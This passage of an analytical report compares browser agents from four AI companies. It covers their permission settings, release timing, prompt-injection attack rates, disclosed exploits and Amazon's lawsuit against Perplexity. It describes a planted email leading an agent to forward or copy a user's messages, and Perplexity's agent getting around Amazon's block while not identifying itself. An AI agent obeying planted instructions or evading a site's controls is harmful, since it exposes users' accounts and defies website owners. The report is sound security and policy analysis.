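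Google had used models to check websites and actions in Chrome's auto browse since the feature launched in January, so it had fewer user approvals left to automate. In the summer, it extended the agent to more products and devices.

On 30 July, Google connected auto browse to Gemini Spark, an agent that automates everyday tasks. With the user's permission, Spark can now use passwords saved in Chrome and accounts the user is already signed in to. Google's earlier Gemini Agent worked in a cloud browser, where the user had to sign in separately. *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* (Coimbra and Dsilva, 2026) lists scheduling apartment viewings and starting a flight booking as example tasks. Spark hands the task back to the user for sensitive actions such as payments.

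That day, Google began opening Spark to AI Pro subscribers in more than 160 additional countries, but at first it released the Chrome connection only in the United States. Most of the new users could therefore delegate tasks to Spark before they could let it use their signed-in browser.

On 18 August, auto browse came to Android phones for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States. Dsilva (2026) writes in *Tap into the power of Gemini in Chrome on Android* that the feature asks for confirmation before "some sensitive tasks", but does not list them. One suggested use is updating a recurring online order. Such a change could raise what a user pays without an ordinary checkout, so a rule that covers only the final payment might miss it.

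Google and Anthropic also moved in opposite directions on planning. By July, Google's auto browse showed the user a plan to review before it started, but the Cowork panel that Anthropic introduced a month later did not.

### Comet at work and at home

Perplexity introduced Comet Enterprise in March 2026, with controls for employers. In *Managing Comet Assistant permissions*, Morales describes two main switches, one for whether the assistant can control the browser at all and one for whether employees get an "Always Allow" option, which lets the assistant act without asking for confirmation. If an employer allows browser control but turns off "Always Allow", employees have to approve the assistant's control case by case.

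Employers can also choose one of three access levels for each domain. Browser Control lets the assistant read and act, Read Only lets it only read, and No Access blocks it. This resembles the two lists of sites in Google's design, except that an administrator sets the levels in advance for every task.

If an employer set the company's webmail to Read Only, a planted email could no longer make Comet forward messages or reply to the attacker from there. But Comet could still read a message and type its contents into another site where it had Browser Control. To prevent that, the employer would have to block Comet from the webmail or restrict it on the other sites.

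The domain settings also override the general switches, which could surprise an administrator. If a company disables the assistant everywhere but has left one domain on Browser Control, the assistant can still act there.

Individual users have simpler controls. TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* describes a panel on Comet's home page where they can block the assistant's tasks on particular sites or turn off its web actions. Perplexity added the panel before it released Comet for phones in November 2025. The permission prompts it announced that month still appear to be the main way consumers approve the assistant's actions. Unlike Anthropic, Perplexity has not replaced user approval with an automatic check, but users who grant ongoing permission avoid many of the same requests.

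### The four companies' settings in November 2026

Anthropic's release notes list no further change to Claude in Chrome's permissions up to 12 November. The notes are weak evidence that nothing changed, because they omit the general release and the new rule on deletions. The table gives the latest settings each company had described by that date. Google's settings are from August, and Perplexity's consumer settings are from November 2025.

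| Measure | Claude in Chrome | OpenAI's cloud browser and Codex extension | Chrome auto browse | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the agent | All paid plans; Enterprise customers must turn it on | Cloud browser: paid plans except Go, in supported regions. Extension: Codex users who add it to Chrome | AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States, on computers and Android | Anyone, free; employers control Enterprise use |
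| Accounts and sites | The user's existing logins; adult and piracy sites blocked; asks before financial sites | Cloud browser: separate logins that persist. Extension: the user's existing logins. Both ask before new sites by default | Existing logins; saved passwords with permission; a model vets new sites | Existing logins; users can block sites, and employers can set three levels of access |
| Actions | No purchases or new accounts; permanent deletions with explicit permission | Cloud browser: payments and bookings after confirmation. Extension: history only after asking each time | Payments handed back to the user | Logins and purchases after a pause |
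| Who approves | A model by default in the Cowork panel; the user or nobody in the other modes | The user, for new sites and for consequential actions in the cloud browser; a model can approve sites there | Models check each action; the user confirms some sensitive tasks | The user, once or with ongoing permission; employers can remove "Always Allow" |

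## Why the companies moved at different speeds

By November 2026, anyone could use Perplexity's agent for free, while Google still restricted auto browse to paying subscribers in the United States. Anthropic and OpenAI fell in between. The four companies have explained some of the motives behind their timetables, but outsiders have to infer the rest, mostly from the order of events.

| Possible reason | What the companies have stated | What outsiders can only infer |
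|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Anthropic tied wider access to lower attack rates; OpenAI tied it to confidence in safety and usability | Google held auto browse back to work on its safeguards |
| Market position | OpenAI closed Atlas partly because people were reluctant to change browsers | Perplexity made Comet free to win users; Google could wait because it already had them |
| Exposure | Apparently nothing about release dates | Google was slow because a flaw in Chrome could affect so many people |
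| Cost and demand | Google made the number of Mariner tasks depend on capacity | Companies kept agents on paid plans to ration computing power |
| Rivalry | Anthropic cited other companies' agents as a reason for urgency | Companies timed their releases to answer one another |

A company's stated motive may be a minor one, because companies have more reason to announce that they are being careful than that they are short of computing power.

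### Measured risk

Anthropic has the best-documented safety motive. When it announced the pilot, it wrote that it still had vulnerabilities to fix before a general release. In November 2025, it cited lower attack rates when it admitted all Max subscribers. A year after the pilot began, Anthropic described the pilot as a way to test the extension while strengthening its defences.

Anthropic's record doesn't show bad results delaying or reversing an expansion, as they should have if measured risk had decided the dates. In August 2025 it reported that 23.6% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, called some of its results "concerning" and admitted only 1,000 people. In September it admitted ten times as many users without a new figure for attack success. In May 2026 the rate was again 23.6%, this time on a harder test of Sonnet 4.6 with the safeguards then in use, and Anthropic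 kept the browser extension open to every paid plan.

The two tests differ, so the agent had not necessarily become less safe. But Anthropic had learned that determined attackers could do much better than its earlier figures suggested, and it responded by improving the safeguards rather than reducing access. That may have been the right choice, but it means the measurements did more to justify opening access than to limit it.

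The main evidence of a delay at OpenAI is The Information's report that worries about prompt injection held up Operator. OpenAI itself did not announce a delay. Six months after launching Operator, OpenAI extended its agent to cheaper plans, although the new model resisted data theft no better than the last version of Operator.

Google released its agent for Chrome four months after announcing it, and published a detailed security design in between. That fits a safety motive, but Google evidently didn't wait for the whole system, because the version it released tracked only one of the two lists of sites in the design. Without a published attack rate for Chrome, outsiders can't tell whether Google had a target rate in mind.

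### Users to win and users to lose

Perplexity had to persuade people to replace their browser, and few would pay $200 a month to try a new one. Making Comet free removed that obstacle. Comet was also already in demand, and millions of people had joined its waitlist by October 2025.

OpenAI's experience with Atlas suggests that people are reluctant to change browsers. After OpenAI announced that it was closing Atlas, James Sun, who spoke for its browser team, said the team had found it much harder to get people to switch than to build features into the browsers they already used. BGR also reported his view that developing a new browser did not make the best use of OpenAI's strengths, its models and agents. OpenAI had promised versions of Atlas for Windows and phones but released it only for the Mac.

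But OpenAI also had a new browser to promote in October 2025, and it limited agent mode to paying subscribers while making the rest of Atlas free. So a company that needs browser users doesn't have to give them an agent. OpenAI already had a large audience in ChatGPT and could more easily wait. Perplexity was smaller, and the assistant was Comet's main attraction.

Google, by contrast, already had Chrome's users and risked losing their trust. If each user faces the same number of attacks, an agent with 100 million users will have no more victims than one with a million only if attacks succeed at most one-hundredth as often. A widely reported theft could also make even people who had never turned on the agent distrust Chrome.

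Google prioritizes testing against attacks that could reach many people, but it hasn't publicly connected this to a release date. Chrome's large number of users explains why Google limited the agent to American subscribers better than it explains why Google waited four months. Google could have begun with a public pilot of 1,000 people, as Anthropic did, and exposed almost none of Chrome's users.

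### Cost and demand

An agent needs much more computing than a chatbot that summarises a page. The chatbot may need to run its model once, while the agent has to run it again after every click. The model behind Operator also considered earlier screenshots. If a model rereads all of them at every step, the number of screenshots it processes over *n* steps is

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

If an agent takes one screenshot per step and reprocesses all the earlier ones each time, a 50-step task involves processing 1,275 screenshots. Developers can discard old screenshots or reuse earlier computation, so this is closer to a worst case than an estimate, but it shows why long tasks can become expensive. None of the four companies appears to have published what a task costs it to run.

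Usage limits are indirect evidence that safety was not the only concern. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Google's auto browse both allowed ten times as much use on the more expensive plan as on the cheaper one. If the limits were only about safety, it would be odd to let people run ten times as many risky tasks because they paid more.

Anthropic's choice of model for its cheaper plan is even harder to explain as a safety measure. By March 2026, it had limited Pro subscribers to Haiku 4.5, its small model, which had the highest attack success rate of the four models tested in November with the new safeguards. Anthropic probably did this to save computing power.

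It is difficult to separate cost from caution as reasons for limiting Anthropic's pilot. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* mentions both the expensive Max plan that testers needed and Anthropic's promise to widen access as safety improved. Anthropic could have chosen 1,000 careful testers from any plan, but Max subscribers may have had more experience with Claude, which would be a safety reason for choosing them.

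Demand may have mattered as much as cost. ChatGPT agent lost most of its weekly paying users within months, so OpenAI had little reason to rush it to free users. On cost, Android Authority linked the closure of Google's Mariner to the computing power that screenshots require.

Perplexity's free release of Comet is the main evidence against this explanation, since Google could surely have afforded to do the same. Cost can explain why a company would prefer to charge for an agent, but whether it charged depended on how much it was willing to spend to gain users.

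### Rivalry

In its pilot announcement, Anthropic wrote that browser agents were "already emerging, making this work especially urgent". This is the clearest case of any of the four companies citing competitors' products as a reason to move. But "this work" seems to mean making browser agents safe at least as much as releasing one. In the next sentence, Anthropic said that solving the safety problems would protect its users and help developers who build agents on its models. It could have done some of the safety research without a public product, though it argued that internal tests were not enough.

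eWeek saw the pilot as putting Claude in direct competition with Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. The dates fit. In the 15 weeks from 9 July to 21 October 2025, Perplexity released Comet and then made it free, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and Atlas, Anthropic began its pilot and Google announced its agent for Chrome. Zenity Labs likewise described Claude in Chrome as following Comet and Atlas.

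Companies may release similar products close together because they are watching one another, or because their models became good enough at about the same time. The release dates are consistent with either explanation. Rivalry also poorly explains the differences in speed, since all four companies faced it. Google announced its agent in the middle of this period but did not release it until January.

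### Whether disclosed exploits delayed anyone

Perplexity made Comet free six weeks after Brave published its Reddit attack and one day after a second Brave report. Perplexity had publicly said the first flaw was fixed, and may have believed it, but the repair was still in dispute. If Perplexity had been setting its schedule in response to outside reports, it would probably have waited at least long enough to investigate the second one.

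The other companies didn't visibly slow down either. Anthropic opened its pilot six days after Brave's publication. OpenAI released Atlas on the day Brave published the screenshot attack on Comet. Anthropic declared its extension generally available in August 2026, the same month Zenity Labs demonstrated hijacks of all four companies' products.

No company has publicly attributed a delay to an exploit in a browser agent. A company might have postponed a release without telling anyone, and Google's four-month wait overlapped with several disclosures. Disclosures had a clearer effect on the products. For example, Perplexity blocked Comet's access to local files after Zenity Labs' report, and Google fixed the flaw behind BragJack a few weeks before it released auto browse.

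PPC Land reported that Amazon also used the disclosures in its lawsuit against Perplexity, quoting one article about CometJacking and another about Comet visiting a phishing site and asking the user for bank details.

### Amazon's lawsuit and the injunction

Websites, as well as the agents' makers, can limit browser agents. In August 2025, Amazon changed its robots.txt file, which lists where automated visitors may go, to restrict access by Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google's Project Mariner, PPC Land reported. The file works mostly as a request, because a program can ignore it.

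Amazon had a longer dispute with Perplexity. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to identify Comet's assistant through a user-agent string, a line of text that websites use to recognize visiting software. Amazon said it set up a technical block in August 2025 and that Perplexity got around it with an update within 24 hours.

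In its letter of 31 October, Amazon argued that this concealment interfered with its efforts to manage security. It objected that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for protecting them. It also complained that Comet didn't offer shoppers the option to add an item to an existing delivery.

Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued that Perplexity's trespass was just as unlawful even though it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

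Perplexity called Amazon's legal threat bullying. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it said that shoppers' Amazon logins stayed on their own devices and that Amazon cared more about showing them advertisements than about making shopping easier. Amazon had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it had its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and was testing an agent that bought from other shops. It did not object to all outside agents, since its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told investors that Amazon was talking to possible partners about them.

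On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, an order meant to apply while the case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission, even if the customers had agreed. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that 2016 case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website could revoke a third party's access even though users had given that party their logins.

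Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop using AI agents in Amazon's systems, to stop creating or using Amazon accounts for them, and to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Perplexity never had to comply, because temporary stays kept the order from taking effect (Ballard Spahr, 2026). On 17 March, Law360 reported that the Ninth Circuit had paused the order for the length of the appeal.

### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

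To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Chesney's ruling had depended on whether Perplexity had authorization. On appeal, Perplexity argued that it had not accessed Amazon's computers. It compared itself to Apple, which it said doesn't access Amazon's computers when someone shops there using Safari, Apple's browser, according to MediaPost's *Perplexity Battles Amazon Over Shopping Agent Ban*.

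Three judges heard the case on 11 June and ruled for Perplexity on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts behind their decision. When a user asks Comet's assistant to find a product, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's browser carries out the instructions and exchanges data with Amazon. Amazon's expert had conceded that Perplexity sent Amazon no direct requests, PPC Land reported.

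The judges reasoned that the CFAA covers access by a person and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. They held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers, and did not decide whether Comet was like Safari.

The judges said *Power Ventures* was different because the company in that case had caused messages to be sent directly through Facebook's systems. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in favour of the accused. They warned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, although the California law defines access more broadly.

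The judges also found that the balance of harms favoured Perplexity. An injunction, Judge Milan Smith wrote, "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. They were assessing the harm Amazon had shown and did not find that Comet was safe for its users. Wang and colleagues had published their leak rates for Comet only that June.

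The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the ruling because large companies often use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to threaten small developers. On that view, the decision matters most to companies that cannot afford a legal fight with a company like Amazon.

### What the ruling leaves open

The decision is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They considered only who "accessed" Amazon under the two computer crime laws, using the evidence available early in the case. The result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy, or one whose maker controls it more closely.

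An agent in a cloud browser might too, because the company's own computers send the requests to the website. Cooley warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. But a cloud browser is often more secure for users, because the agent starts without their saved logins. The ruling therefore gives companies a legal reason to prefer the design that exposes more of a user's accounts. It can't explain their earlier choices, because all four already had agents in users' own browsers by August 2026.

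Claude in Chrome and auto browse also act through the user's browser, so Anthropic and Google could probably make much the same argument as Perplexity. The court did not rule on their products.

Amazon can still bring other claims. Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, unfair competition and trespass to chattels (interference with someone's property), and cites an earlier case that gives good reason to take them seriously. The data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles did not violate the CFAA, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages.

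Shoppers could also face claims. The judges noted that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, which its customers have accepted. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users if they are the ones accessing the site. He sees a danger in letting websites create legal traps for ordinary browsing, but also asks why the law should ignore a clear refusal like Amazon's.

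On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive" agents (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit by telling the judges something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If the allegation concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, it could undermine the fact the ruling depended on.

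The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized agent had violated Amazon's terms. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could not see passwords or payment methods. Amazon could block Muse without a court order as long as it could recognize the agent, which helps explain why Amazon cared so much about Comet's failure to identify itself.

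None of this visibly slowed Perplexity. It released Comet for Android about two weeks after Amazon sued, and introduced Comet Enterprise in March 2026, the same month as the injunction. The injunction would have kept Comet's agent out of Amazon's store but would not have taken the browser off the market.

### Employers who block the agents

In December 2025, the research firm Gartner advised companies' security chiefs to block all AI browsers "in the foreseeable future", as quoted in Thurrott's *Gartner*. Gartner mainly objected that the browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the dangers Gartner had in mind, including prompt injection, stolen passwords, agents that make expensive mistakes when buying for the company, and employees who have an agent complete their security training.

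A ban like this can prevent harm even if nobody attacks the agent. Gartner's audience of security chiefs also had reason to favour it, because the time the agent would have saved is mostly other people's.

Anthropic opened its extension to Team and Enterprise customers that same month, so Gartner's advice did not delay it. Anthropic left the extension off by default for Enterprise customers, and three months later Perplexity gave employers ways to block Comet's assistant. Both decisions suit the cautious customers Gartner was addressing, but the two companies could have made them without its advice, since large employers commonly expect to control their staff's software. Employees at companies that followed Gartner's advice had no approved browser agent at work, no matter how early developers released one.
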